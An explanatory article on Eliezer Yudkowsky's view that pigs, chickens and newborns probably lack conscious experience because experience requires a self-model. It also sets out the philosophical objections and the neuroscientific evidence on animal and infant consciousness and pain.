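# Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims that infants and most animals probably lack conscious experience

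## What Yudkowsky has said about animals and infants

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and started LessWrong, the discussion site at the centre of what its members call the rationalist community. He is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. For more than a decade he has also held that pigs, chickens and newborn babies probably have no conscious experiences, because he thinks having an experience requires a mind that models itself.

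Suppose a pig steps on a nail. Nerves in its foot detect the damage and send a signal to the brain, and the pig squeals and pulls the foot away. Nobody doubts this, but people disagree about whether the pig also feels pain. The feeling of pain, if there is any, is an example of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If there is anything it is like to be the pig, then the pig has phenomenal consciousness. Sentience has several meanings, but here it means the capacity to have experiences, above all pleasure and pain. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Many people who believe that the pig feels pain conclude that it is a moral patient, so the question of whether pigs have experiences also matters for the ethics of farming.

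Yudkowsky accepts that infants and most animals have pain signals and react to them, for example by squealing, but he denies that they feel pain. He has said so in several places over the years, sometimes at length and sometimes in a one-line joke, with varying confidence.

### The 2014 Facebook post

In 2014 Yudkowsky set out his view in a long Facebook post, which started a long debate in the comments. He warned readers that he was using "naive and wrong language for lack of anything better", then wrote that, according to his model, "a pig that grunts in satisfaction is not experiencing simplified qualia of pleasure". He was rejecting even the common assumption that a pig has a plainer version of human feelings, with less thought attached. In his account, the pig lacks most of what is needed for there to be someone to enjoy anything.

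He explained the idea by comparing the pig with a simple artificial neural network. When such a network makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it does better next time. Few people think the network feels this correction as pain, because they don't imagine anyone inside it. Yudkowsky argued that people do imagine someone inside the pig, an "inner listener" who feels the pleasure or pain. He thought that the pig, like the network, has no such listener.

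His example was a contented pig, so his denial covers enjoyment as well as suffering. If he is right, a pig feels neither, however well or badly a farm treats it.

The post expresses some uncertainty, although one complaint about it is that it expresses none. Yudkowsky introduced his claims with "my model says" and wrote that reflectivity (thinking about the mind's own states) and a big frontal cortex are "probably critical" for an inner listener. His conclusion about the pig depends on that premise, so it can be no more certain than the premise. However, he gave no number for "probably", and he stated the conclusion about the pig without qualification.

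### Newborns

Yudkowsky's most emphatic known sentence on the subject is about babies. The LessWrong user Jemist quotes it in *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, together with two other passages from the same text. Another writer credits one of those two passages to the 2014 Facebook post, so the sentence about babies very probably comes from that post or the debate under it.

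Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "very averse to anyone producing pain in a newborn baby", but that he would be "truly shocked (like, fairies-in-the-garden shocked)" to find newborns sentient. People are about as sure that there are no fairies in the garden as they are of anything, so the comparison suggests he is close to certain that newborns are not sentient. Most summaries of his view say only "probably".

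Yudkowsky's reason for the aversion was that pain at that age "might lose utility in future sentient-moments later", where utility means roughly how well things go for someone. Even if a newborn feels nothing at the time, its brain reacts to damage and the effects can last, so the child's experiences could be worse once it becomes sentient.

Yudkowsky's reason for not hurting a newborn is therefore the person it will become. That reason doesn't apply to a chicken, which in his view will never be sentient. One commenter under Jemist's post took him to mean that hurting a baby is harmful only so far as it affects the child's later conscious life. The commenter objected that this contradicts moral intuition, because anyone who sees a baby screaming wants to relieve it there and then. That is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's reason, but he still opposed hurting newborns. Reporting only that he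 thinks they feel nothing leaves out that opposition, which he stated in the same sentence.

The third passage in Jemist's selection is more tentative. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not totally sure" that people are conscious when they are absorbed in an activity and have stopped reflecting on themselves, and that he gives "serious consideration" to the proposition that he himself is conscious only when he happens to wonder whether he is. Critics like to quote the passage because it sounds so strange, but he made clear that he was entertaining an idea, so it is weak evidence of what he believes. It mainly shows how far he was willing to follow his own model.

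In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, the blogger Rival Voices quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would be "more shocked to discover that a newborn baby was sentient" than to discover the same of a cow. Rival Voices dates the remark to 2015 but does not describe the setting. The year could instead be that of a blog page about Yudkowsky's views, which went up in December 2015 with a title announcing a debate on animal consciousness. The remark fits the "fairies" sentence well. It does not show how unlikely he thought it was that cows are sentient, but it does show that he thought it was even less likely that newborns are, which is the reverse of what many people would expect.

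Another comment on babies, harder to interpret, appears under the LessWrong post *Why Bayes?*, which uses the biblical judgment of Solomon to teach probabilistic reasoning. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon finds the true mother by proposing to cut the child in half. A reader commented that the woman who would give up the baby to save it was the right person to raise it, whoever had given birth to it. Someone praised the point in a reply, questioned whether giving birth to a child makes anyone its owner, and added that "sufficiently young babies are plausibly not sentient". Others in the thread treat this reply as Yudkowsky's. Their examples of advanced machines are IBM's Watson and the walking robot BigDog, which suggests the early 2010s. That would make the comment one of his earliest on the subject, perhaps older than the Facebook post.

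"Plausibly" is much weaker than "fairies-in-the-garden shocked". It is also unclear what Yudkowsky meant by "sentient" in the comment. When a reader asked, someone gave a definition that excludes animals and includes healthy adult humans, but that answer seems to have come from another user, since participants went on to regret that Yudkowsky had not clarified the term himself. Some thought he meant "sapient", or able to reason and judge. Others thought he used "sentient" and "person" interchangeably. If either group was right, the remark is fairly ordinary, because few people think that a newborn can reason like an adult. In the Facebook passages, however, he writes about qualia and whether there is "someone to experience" a pleasure, so those passages are plainly about experience itself.

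### Chickens, from GPT-3 to 2025

In a Twitter (now X) post, apparently from 2021, Yudkowsky compared chickens with GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, a system that continues whatever text a user gives it. Jemist reproduces the post in full. Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to say he did not understand why people who worry about the suffering of chickens do not also worry about GPT-3. He added that he did understand, but "it’s just not a charitable understanding". He ended, "Anyway, they’re both unsentient so no worries."

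Most of the post mocks other people's reasoning. Yudkowsky suspected that they had no worked-out account of what makes a mind sentient and were relying on their sympathies, which extend more readily to birds than to software. Only the last sentence states his own view, and he doesn't qualify it with "probably" or mention a model. Taken literally, it is his most confident known statement about an animal. But it is an offhand remark at the end of a joke, and the longer, more careful passage from 2014 is a better guide to what he thinks and why.

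In a reply under Jemist's post, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave what he described as his reading of Yudkowsky's position. He wrote several paragraphs in the first person and inside quotation marks, introducing them with phrases such as "My model of Eliezer says". The speaker in these paragraphs claims to know many components of the algorithm that produces consciousness. Soares wrote all of these paragraphs himself, but readers could easily mistake them for Yudkowsky's own words and misquote him.

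The same reply mentions the mirror test, in which a researcher marks an animal's body where the animal can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it uses the mirror to find the mark. Soares's version of Yudkowsky calls the test a decent proxy for "at least one item" on a long list of requirements. Later accounts simplify this, presenting the test as the standard Yudkowsky uses to decide which animals are conscious. Soares had suggested only that failing the test is evidence, but not proof, that an animal isn't conscious.

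*Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, an August 2023 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, reports that lots of people had given Yudkowsky's views on animal consciousness as their reason for not being vegan. According to Rival Voices, he argued the same year at Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets, that newborns are not conscious. This is reasonable evidence that he still held the view about nine years after the Facebook post, but because Rival Voices doesn't quote him, it doesn't show how confidently he put it or what qualifications he made.

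In November 2025 Yudkowsky again posted about chickens on X, and this time the post spread far beyond his usual audience and drew much ridicule. Rival Voices, writing at the time, summarises his position as the claim that chickens do not have qualia. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense*, a later critique by Bentham's Bulldog, attributes to him the view that chickens, other animals that people eat, and newborn babies are "probably not conscious". The first paraphrase is stronger than the second, and neither is a substitute for his own wording.

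Rival Voices presents the new controversy as one about chickens, and found the comparison between a newborn and a cow by searching for older statements. So at least some of what people were reading about babies that month was around ten years old. By contrast, the Bentham's Bulldog essay combines the points about babies and chickens into a single claim, as if Yudkowsky had made them together.

### Animals, newborns and older children

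Yudkowsky's claims about animals and about newborns rest on the same theory, but they are separate claims. His quoted statements about animals concern pigs and chickens, and mention cows only by comparison. His remarks on reflectivity and the frontal cortex make it reasonable to infer that he denies experience to most animals, since most have less of both than a pig does. However, the quotations do not show exactly which species he would group with humans as having experience.

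A human baby will grow into a creature that reflects on itself, so the question about newborns is whether the necessary machinery already works at birth. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's theory, decide that pigs model themselves well enough to qualify, and still agree with him about newborns. His remark about the cow is slightly closer to that position. Rival Voices reverses the emphasis in a list of what are said to be Yudkowsky's actual views, where newborns "probably" lack experience and the claim about chickens has no such qualifier. The surviving quotations about babies, though, are mostly firmer than those about animals.

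Yudkowsky is sometimes also said to have claimed that children might gain an inner listener only at around the age of six. This would be much more surprising than the other two claims, because a five-year-old can talk about what hurts. None of the statements quoted above supports it. Yudkowsky wrote of newborns and "sufficiently young" babies, and Rival Voices, who set out to collect the oddest consequences of his position, lists nothing about older children. The mirror test would not give that age either, since children begin to pass it during their second year, as one participant in the *Why Bayes?* discussion pointed out. Without a quotation from Yudkowsky, the claim is hearsay, and even its usual wording, with "might", describes only a possibility he was considering.

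## The case that experience requires a self-model

Yudkowsky's claims about pigs, chickens and newborns share the premise that a creature has experiences only if its mind models itself. He has never set out the argument for this premise in one place, so readers have to assemble it from the 2014 Facebook debate, his older writing on consciousness, and explanations by his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

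### From talk about experience to a self-model

The argument begins with what people say about experience. Adults say that red has a redness nobody can put into words, and schoolchildren wonder whether their friends see green the same way they do. In his reply under *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, Soares suggested collecting such remarks and asking what causes them, instead of asking what consciousness is. Even if the word "consciousness" turns out to stand for a confusion, the remarks are physical events with causes in the brain, and a theory has to explain them.

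Yudkowsky's case against philosophical zombies gives a reason to think this search would also find experience itself. A zombie is an imagined being that matches a person atom for atom but has no experiences. Because its brain works the same way, it would make all the same remarks about the redness of red. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, since people seem to notice their own awareness and then talk about it. If experience helps cause that talk, someone who traced the talk back through the brain should find the experience.

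David Chalmers, a leading defender of the zombie argument, objected that Yudkowsky had argued only against the view that experience has no effects. Zombies could be possible even if that view is false, Chalmers said in a comment quoted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. The self-model argument can still hold if Chalmers is right, because it assumes only that experience affects what people say and that the cause is an algorithm, a way of processing information.

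Soares set a strict standard for finding the right algorithm. A mind running it should talk about experience for the same reasons people do, and what it says should be correct in the same way. A program that learned to describe the redness of red from human books would not meet this standard, because it would only be repeating what other minds had said.

Yudkowsky thinks the algorithm includes a model of the mind that runs it. His reason is probably that a mind cannot correctly report "I am in pain" unless it represents both the pain and itself as the one who has it. Without a self-model, it could still produce the words, but they would not describe anything it had detected about itself.

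This shows only that reporting an experience requires a self-model. A creature might feel pain without being able to report it. Soares acknowledged that explaining why people make claims about qualia is not the same as asserting that everything with qualia must make them. Yudkowsky must therefore also show that the self-model helps produce the experience as well as describe it.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that explaining reports of experience would explain the experience itself. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (2025), he considers a being whose brain encodes red as a basic concept with no parts, so it insists that redness is impossible to describe. The encoding would explain the insistence, but Alexander cannot see why the being would experience anything, and he admits that the argument confuses him.

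### What the neural network lacks

Yudkowsky uses a neural network to illustrate what he thinks a self-model adds. Suppose a small network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs labels a cat as a dog. The training algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly, so that the same photograph would now get a score closer to "cat". Few people think this correction hurts anyone, even though it broadly resembles pain in that something goes wrong and the system changes in a way that makes it less likely to happen again.

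An engineer could make the resemblance closer by giving the network many more weights, a memory of what led to each error, and a recorded squeal to play whenever it made a mistake. None of these additions would give the network a representation of itself as the thing being corrected, which, on Yudkowsky's account, it would need before it could suffer.

Yudkowsky wrote that once a mind has the right kind of self-model, "we can put very simple algorithms on top of that", even one as simple as adjusting a network's weights, and the result will feel like something.

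This is why Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a pig's pain is a simpler version of human pain. He thinks the feeling itself depends on the self-model, whereas many people think the raw feeling would remain if you took away a human's thoughts about it. He accepts that pigs process damage and that their brains run processes much like those that people feel as emotions, but he thinks they lack the self-model that would make the damage hurt.

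It also explains why evidence of shared brain areas does not persuade him. In the 2014 debate he predicted that researchers would point to an area that lights up in sad humans and say that pigs have it too. He answered that "Emotions are just plain simpler than inner listeners", and that he would expect similar areas even in birds. He said he would be impressed if someone explained how an inner listener works, identified the brain functions responsible, and then found those functions in animals. This test is demanding because there is no agreed account of how an inner listener works in humans.

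### Soares's watch

Jemist could see why self-modelling might matter, but not why Yudkowsky was nearly sure that it did. Soares answered with an analogy based on his own understanding of Yudkowsky's thinking.

In the analogy, a tribe finds a watch. Some members think sunlight drives the hands, and others think spirits do. One member unscrews the back and sees gears. He already knows an arrangement of gears that would turn the hands exactly as they do, and the gears he can see match it. He has not taken the whole watch apart, but he can be fairly confident that something like his mechanism drives it. The others do not understand gears, so they regard his explanation as just one more theory and wonder why he is so sure.

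Soares thinks Yudkowsky sees himself as being like the man who understands gears. In Soares's account, Yudkowsky listed what people say about consciousness, examined his own mind, and worked out what an algorithm would have to do to produce such remarks. He had to do this without cheating, for example by assuming a sensor inside the head that has feelings about a picture of the world. He concluded that the algorithm must do certain things, which Soares calls X, Y and Z. Minds that can do these things should show other signs of it, and Soares says Yudkowsky observes those signs in humans and "their absence in chickens".

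The analogy explains how someone could be confident without having done an experiment. However, the man with the watch can draw its gears in the dirt for the others to inspect, whereas Soares never says what X, Y and Z are. An hourglass also measures time without gears, so understanding a watch does not show that gears are necessary. Similarly, knowing how human experience works would not by itself show that a chicken's brain cannot produce experience in some other way.

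It is easier to guess which signs are missing in newborns, because their brains are immature and Yudkowsky presumably thinks they have not yet built the self-model. But a baby cannot report anything whether or not it has a self-model, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Bensinger's correction and his own guess

Jemist took Yudkowsky to believe that self-modelling is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Bensinger corrected this: "Necessary, not sufficient." He added that he did not think Yudkowsky had described what would be sufficient, and that Yudkowsky might not know.

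The correction matters because a laptop tracks its own temperature and battery, which is a crude self-model. If any self-model were sufficient, the laptop would be conscious. Yudkowsky wrote that "certain types of reflectivity" are critical, which suggests that not every self-model is sufficient. Jemist's reading is still understandable, since Yudkowsky's remark about putting simple algorithms on top of a self-model does sound like a claim of sufficiency. Yudkowsky's conclusion about pigs requires only that a self-model be necessary, because a pig that lacks a necessary ingredient has no experiences.

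Bensinger is much less sure about animals. In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, he wrote that he was uncertain whether chickens are conscious and wanted to see consciousness broken down into parts before hearing confident claims either way. His "low-confidence best guess" was that consciousness evolved in response to language.

He compared a monkey's screams with human speech. A monkey has to scream roughly when it is hungry or hurt, or others will stop responding, but a scream carries little information and the monkey's inner state can be arbitrarily incoherent. A person who talks gives others an account of past actions, motives and plans, and listeners notice when the parts do not fit together. Bensinger thinks that this put pressure on human brains to represent a single overall state of the self and keep their behaviour consistent with it, and that there was almost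 no such pressure before language.

He also questioned whether a conscious chicken would necessarily suffer from its injuries. Noticing damage and learning to avoid it are simple functions that engineers already know how to build, so he would be surprised if consciousness had evolved to perform them. He imagined a robot with a conscious part that protects the body but experiences the job as a video game, enjoying the points it scores for an undamaged arm.

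Bensinger offered some evidence that suffering is more complicated than it feels. Hypnosis can help people manage pain, and their suffering seems to depend heavily on how they interpret what is happening to them. He also cited the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay, who proposed that humans evolved to feel more pain than other primates because they could expect help, for example during childbirth. Her proposal supports the idea that human pain is unusual, but it does little for Yudkowsky's case because she explicitly did not claim that animals feel no pain.

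Sam Rosen, replying to Bensinger, argued that evolution usually proceeds by small steps, so it would be strange if pain, hunger, thirst and lust were all unconscious in our ancestors and all became conscious in one species, while the immune system and bone growth stayed unconscious. Bensinger answered by describing the pressure that language creates. That pressure is a plausible reason for a brain to build a consistent story about itself, but it does not show that pain felt like nothing before there was a story.

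Even if Bensinger's guess is right, it does not support Yudkowsky's claim about babies. When someone asked about children who grow up without language, Bensinger replied that his argument was "evolutionary, not developmental". Language may have led human brains to evolve consciousness, and a child with such a brain could be conscious before learning to speak.

### Block's distinction and higher-order theories

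In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour. He argued that one could exist without the other. In an experiment by George Sperling, people glimpsed a grid of letters and said they had seen them all, but could name only a few before the memory faded. Perhaps they experienced every letter but had access to only some.

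Rival Voices thinks Yudkowsky merges the two kinds of consciousness, and expresses this both as an equation and as "no P without A", meaning no phenomenal consciousness without access consciousness. The equation is a stronger claim because it also implies that access is enough for experience. A pig with a sore foot can use information about the injury to limp, guard the foot and avoid the place where it got hurt, so it seems to have at least some access consciousness in Block's sense. If access were enough, the pig would feel pain, which would be a problem for Yudkowsky's view that most animals probably lack conscious experience.

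Rival Voices avoids this result by adding "self-awareness" to the definition of access, and only that addition excludes the pig. So Yudkowsky's position is better described as a claim about self-awareness than about access. Cube Flipper discusses the same reading in *On the phenomenological shift known as stream entry* (2026) and suggests that Yudkowsky either mistakes a kind of self-reflective thinking for consciousness or chooses to value that kind of thinking.

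Rival Voices also classes the view as a higher-order theory, which fits better. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in that state or, in some versions, is able to do so. A pig might have a pain state and act on it, but if the pig could not represent itself as being in pain, the state would not be conscious. Most philosophers of mind reject higher-order theories, and a standard objection is that these theories seem to rule out experience in animals. Yudkowsky accepts that most animals probably lack experience.

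The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* uses "self-consciousness" to mean an organism's capacity to represent its own mental states, and treats it separately from sentience. Researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees are self-conscious. If Yudkowsky is right that sentience depends on self-consciousness, chimpanzees' sentience is in doubt too.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers was the best-known defender of a view like Yudkowsky's, which he reached by a similar route, but he later abandoned it. In *Brute Experience* (1989) he argued that animals' experiences are all non-conscious, like those of a driver who steers around obstacles while thinking about something else. He then gave up the higher-order theory, and in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) he favoured the global workspace theory, which holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes it available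 to many of its systems at once. He argued that animal minds resemble the human workspace to different degrees, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether the resemblance is close enough for animals to be conscious.

Daniel Dennett's support for this view is less certain. Yudkowsky, who had not read much of Dennett's work, once said that Dennett "does seem to be trying to do the same sort of thing". Both men wanted to explain why people say what they say about consciousness. Some readers have taken a 1995 paper by Dennett to mean that only humans are conscious, but in a later panel discussion he said without reservation that chickens and octopuses are conscious. He thought that consciousness comes in degrees and that language makes the human kind far richer. In a passage quoted under Jemist's post, he credited dogs and other animals with "some modest capacities for noticing their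 noticings".

The psychologist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory also ties consciousness to a kind of self-model, the brain's model of its own attention. Responding to Dennett, Graziano argued that any animal able to direct its attention must have such a model, and guessed that most mammals and birds have one. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that experience requires a self-model and still think that chickens have experiences, if the self-model doesn't have to be very detailed.

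### Adults and older children

If experience depends on a self-model, it might stop whenever the self-model stops running. Yudkowsky has said he takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is. Rival Voices compares this to a refrigerator light that comes on only when someone opens the door, so anyone who checks wrongly concludes that it was on all along.

Yudkowsky said only that this answer was "on the table" and put most of his probability on other answers, a qualification that people often leave out when they quote him.

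This conclusion does not follow from his premise. Carruthers's old theory required only that a state be available for the mind to think about, so a pianist absorbed in playing could still be conscious of the music. David Rosenthal, another higher-order theorist, requires an actual thought about the state, but he holds that such thoughts are usually unconscious and need not interrupt the playing. Yudkowsky's suggestion is more extreme because it would require deliberate wondering.

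Yudkowsky's view resembles one in the academic literature. In *On-off synecdoche*, Martinez-Saito proposes that subjective experience is intermittent because the brain calls up its model of the self only when that model helps it draw inferences. But this model also represents the body and its actions, and does not obviously require anyone to wonder about consciousness.

Yudkowsky also allowed that the self-model might develop late. Bentham's Bulldog quotes him as saying that he would not be very surprised if a typical child first had an inner listener at six. He did not say this was likely, but if it were true, a younger child could sincerely report pain that no one felt.

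### The theory he has not published

Yudkowsky has repeatedly said that he has a model of qualia, but he has not published it in full. One commenter under Jemist's post found it hard to believe that he has a working theory that differs in important ways from existing ones, yet thinks it is not worth writing up. Jemist suggested that Yudkowsky might be keeping it private because a detailed theory could help someone program a conscious being.

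That might justify the secrecy, but readers still cannot check the most important steps. They do not know which types of reflectivity he considers necessary, how he would detect them in a chicken, or why he rules out other features of the brain. Jemist listed several, including how the brain combines sight, sound and touch into one scene and how it predicts its next sensory input. Yudkowsky, as Soares portrays him, says he can see that these have little to do with consciousness, but does not show how.

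When critics in the 2014 debate pressed Yudkowsky on his confidence, he answered that they had named neither a possibility he hadn't considered nor a new problem with what he called "the best interim theory". Rob Wiblin replied that nobody yet knows what causes consciousness, so it made no sense to assume that animals lack it until someone proved otherwise. Wiblin's point is hard to answer without the full theory. Yudkowsky may well have the best explanation he has come across, but the right one may not have occurred to anyone yet. Jemist found the self-model theory worth taking seriously and gave it a probability of about 15%.

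## The case that animals and infants have experiences

Yudkowsky has not published his full theory, so critics cannot check it step by step. Most argue instead from particular cases, such as people who seem to feel a great deal while barely reflecting on themselves, or animals whose brains and behaviour resemble ours.

### Experience without self-reflection

In the 2014 Facebook debate, the philosopher David Pearce argued that people have many of their most intense experiences when self-reflection fails. One of his examples was blind panic. Someone who is suffocating, or fleeing a fire in a crowded cinema, is in no state to think about their own mind, yet few experiences are worse. In a comment reproduced in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, Pearce asked whether, if experience required reflection, panic would stop being unpleasant as it became uncontrollable.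 Another example was nightmares, in which people feel terror but rarely examine what is happening to them. He also cited experiments in which electrically stimulating the limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, produced very intense experiences in awake people.

Pearce's example of autism is weaker, because Yudkowsky can reject Pearce's description of the condition. Pearce said that autistic children have profound deficits in self-modelling, and asked whether Yudkowsky's theory implies that they are less conscious than other children. But many autistic people describe their inner lives in detail, which they could not do without a self-model. Others do not speak, but that is poor evidence that they lack a self-model.

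Some meditators also report vivid experience with little sense of self. Rival Voices reported that near the end of a week-long retreat, the body stopped feeling like "the main thing" and seemed to be the same kind of thing as everything else. Afterwards the visual field seemed wider and sharper. But Rival Voices also felt that "the main thing" had moved to somewhere behind the head, so some sense of an observer apparently remained. Jemist raised a similar objection in *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, citing the "ego death" that people report on psychedelics. Jemist suggested that Yudkowsky might answer that this state takes more self-modelling than usual.

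Yudkowsky could also reply that all these reports come from people with self-models, usually after the event. During a panic, the brain stores information about the danger, the racing heart and the urge to run. When the person calms down, the self-model might use this information to produce the memory "I was terrified", even if nobody felt terror at the time, and no later report could rule this out.

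This reply creates a problem for his own argument, which starts from what people say about their experiences and assumes that they are detecting something real. If people can falsely remember an entire episode of terror, it is hard to know which of their reports to trust. People also report some experiences as they happen, as when someone having a panic attack says that they feel as if they are dying.

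A more modest reply is that the necessary self-model runs all the time, without deliberate reflection. The person in the cinema would then still represent themselves as in danger and would feel the panic. This is more plausible, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet. A pig running from a fire must also keep track of its own body and what threatens it, so Yudkowsky would need to say what the panicking human's self-model contains that the pig's does not.

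In *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Rob Bensinger replied to the example of nightmares. He noted that frightening dreams are common but dreams of physical agony are not, and suggested that unusual states of mind may allow fear more readily than agony. Perhaps pain needs more machinery than fear. But a sleeping person usually has no injury, so the lack of pain signals from the body may be enough to explain the difference.

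### What animals share with humans

Most scientists who have expressed a view think that all mammals are conscious. The critical essay that quotes Pearce summarises two reviews that support this view. In one, Anil Seth, Bernard Baars and David Edelman listed features that distinguish conscious from unconscious states in humans, then looked for them in other mammals. When people are awake, their brains show fast, irregular, low-amplitude electrical activity, which disappears in deep coma and under general anaesthesia. Conscious perception involves widespread brain activity and depends on the thalamocortical system, the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Other mammals have all these features, and the thalamocortical system first appeared more than 100 million years ago.

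The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied emotion by comparing what people say they feel, what their brains are doing at the time, and how animals behave when the corresponding parts of their brains are active. He found that the brain systems behind basic emotions are ancient and that mammals share them. Electrically stimulating these systems makes people report emotions and animals behave as if they had them. Animals also seek out addictive drugs, and their preferences are a good guide to which drugs people will become addicted to.

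Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find shared emotional areas. His theory allows for them because he thinks pigs lack the self-model that would turn activity in those areas into a feeling. According to the essay, this gives the human brain a special power for no good reason. That objection is not quite fair, since Yudkowsky is proposing an extra mechanism and human brains do have abilities that pig brains lack. But neither review shows that fear is felt because of this mechanism, and the features that Seth, Baars and Edelman listed do distinguish conscious from unconscious humans.

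The two reviews are less informative about chickens, because birds do not have a layered cortex like a mammal's. For birds, critics can cite New York University's *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), a statement by scientists and philosophers. It finds "strong scientific support for attributions of conscious experience" to mammals and birds, which include pigs and chickens. It makes a weaker claim about all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, for which it finds "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience. It adds that it is "irresponsible to ignore" such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

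Some of the evidence behind the declaration concerns very simple animals. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) describes a study in which bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without reward, apparently in play. The study makes it harder to dismiss insects as simple machines, but it cannot show that the bees enjoyed rolling the balls.

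More than 280 researchers had signed the declaration when it came out in April 2024, and the number later rose to 480. A critic writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called the declaration a "broad overstatement" and warned that it could harm research. Yudkowsky therefore disagrees with many specialists, but their signatures do not refute his theory, because the declaration leaves open which theory of consciousness is correct.

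### What newborns' brains do

Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on babies without adequate pain relief, partly because many doctors thought newborns responded to injury only by reflex. Later brain research made that position much harder to defend.

*fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (Goksan, Hartley and colleagues, 2015) compared brain scans of ten healthy babies less than a week old with scans of ten adults, taken while a blunt pin was pressed against one foot. Each press lasted about a second and did not break the skin. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults, 18 also became active in the babies. These 18 included the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain feels. The babies also seemed more sensitive, since a force that activated less than 1% of the adult brain activated 14% of theirs.

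The two missing regions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which help adults attach emotional significance to pain and judge what it means for them. The researchers therefore thought that newborns might not feel everything that makes pain unpleasant for adults, but still concluded that the experience was probably similar. The scans cannot show whether the babies felt anything, because the same regions might respond to damage without producing an experience. The babies also drifted between sleep and quiet wakefulness during the scans, and three of the adults fell asleep.

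Later studies give a mixed picture of how unpleasant the pain might be. Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) looked in newborns for patterns of brain activity that track adults' reports of pain, in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*. *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis* reports a similar comparison. Newborns' responses matched an adult pattern that predicts how intense people say a pain is, but not the pattern that researchers associate with the word "unpleasant". A newborn's brain may represent unpleasantness differently, so the missing pattern does not show that the babies felt no distress.

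*Differential maturation of the brain networks* (Jones, Batalle and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 372 infants and 98 adults, and measured how strongly activity in 12 pain-related brain regions was linked while the participants rested. The connections for sensing pain matured first, then those for its emotional side. By full term both were well developed, but the prefrontal connections that adults use to evaluate pain were still weak. This is roughly what Yudkowsky might expect, given the importance he attaches to the frontal cortex. But nobody in the study received a painful stimulus, so the study shows which connections exist but doesn't show what babies feel when something hurts them.

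Other researchers have looked for signs of consciousness in general. When a face flashes on a screen long enough for an adult to report seeing it, a burst of activity appears in the adult's brain about 300 milliseconds later. If the flash is too short to be noticed, the burst doesn't appear. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013), Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for this burst in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. They found it in every age group, although in the youngest it was weak and started only after about 900 milliseconds. Bower reported in *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains* that some scientists doubted whether the signal reflected conscious experience. Kouider's study included no newborns.

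In one experiment, newborns repeatedly hear the same short sequence of tones, then a sequence that breaks the overall pattern. Adults generally show a late brain response to this change only when they are conscious, and newborns show a similar response. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) reviewed this and other recent research in *Consciousness in the cradle* and concluded that it favours consciousness at birth or shortly after, possibly even in the last third of pregnancy.

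Two members of that team, Frohlich and Bayne, later described their method in more detail in *Markers of consciousness in infants* (2024). They proposed looking for an age at which several independent signs of consciousness appear together, since any one sign could mislead. They judged consciousness likely by five months, "if not earlier", and thought it plausible that newborns have at least brief periods of it. However, they saw no easy way for their method to show whether an infant feels pain or merely processes damage, which is the distinction Yudkowsky draws.

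His view of newborns also has more support among theories of consciousness than critics usually acknowledge. In *Infant Consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira (2026) explains that some higher-order theories imply that young infants are not conscious, because the theories require prefrontal abilities that develop late. Another theory ties conscious vision to feedback loops within the brain's sensory areas, and these loops seem underdeveloped before six or seven months.

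Most specialists nevertheless think that newborns are conscious. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, received answers from 247 people attending two conferences on consciousness. Of these, 75% said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and the rest were undecided. Asked when self-consciousness begins, 175 respondents chose some time after birth. Given these totals, at least 114 of the 247 think babies have experiences before they become self-conscious. The survey did not define self-consciousness, so some respondents may have meant something richer than the self-model Yudkowsky requires. It also had no questions about pigs or chickens, but 92% of respondents thought that at least some cats are conscious, and 74% thought the same of fish.

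### Mirrors and self-models

Even if Yudkowsky is right that experience requires a self-model, pigs, chickens and babies might have one. A common test for self-models is the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He put red dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees that were already used to mirrors, and they touched the marks when they woke and saw their reflections. Children in Western countries usually begin to pass at about 18 months, and most pass by age two.

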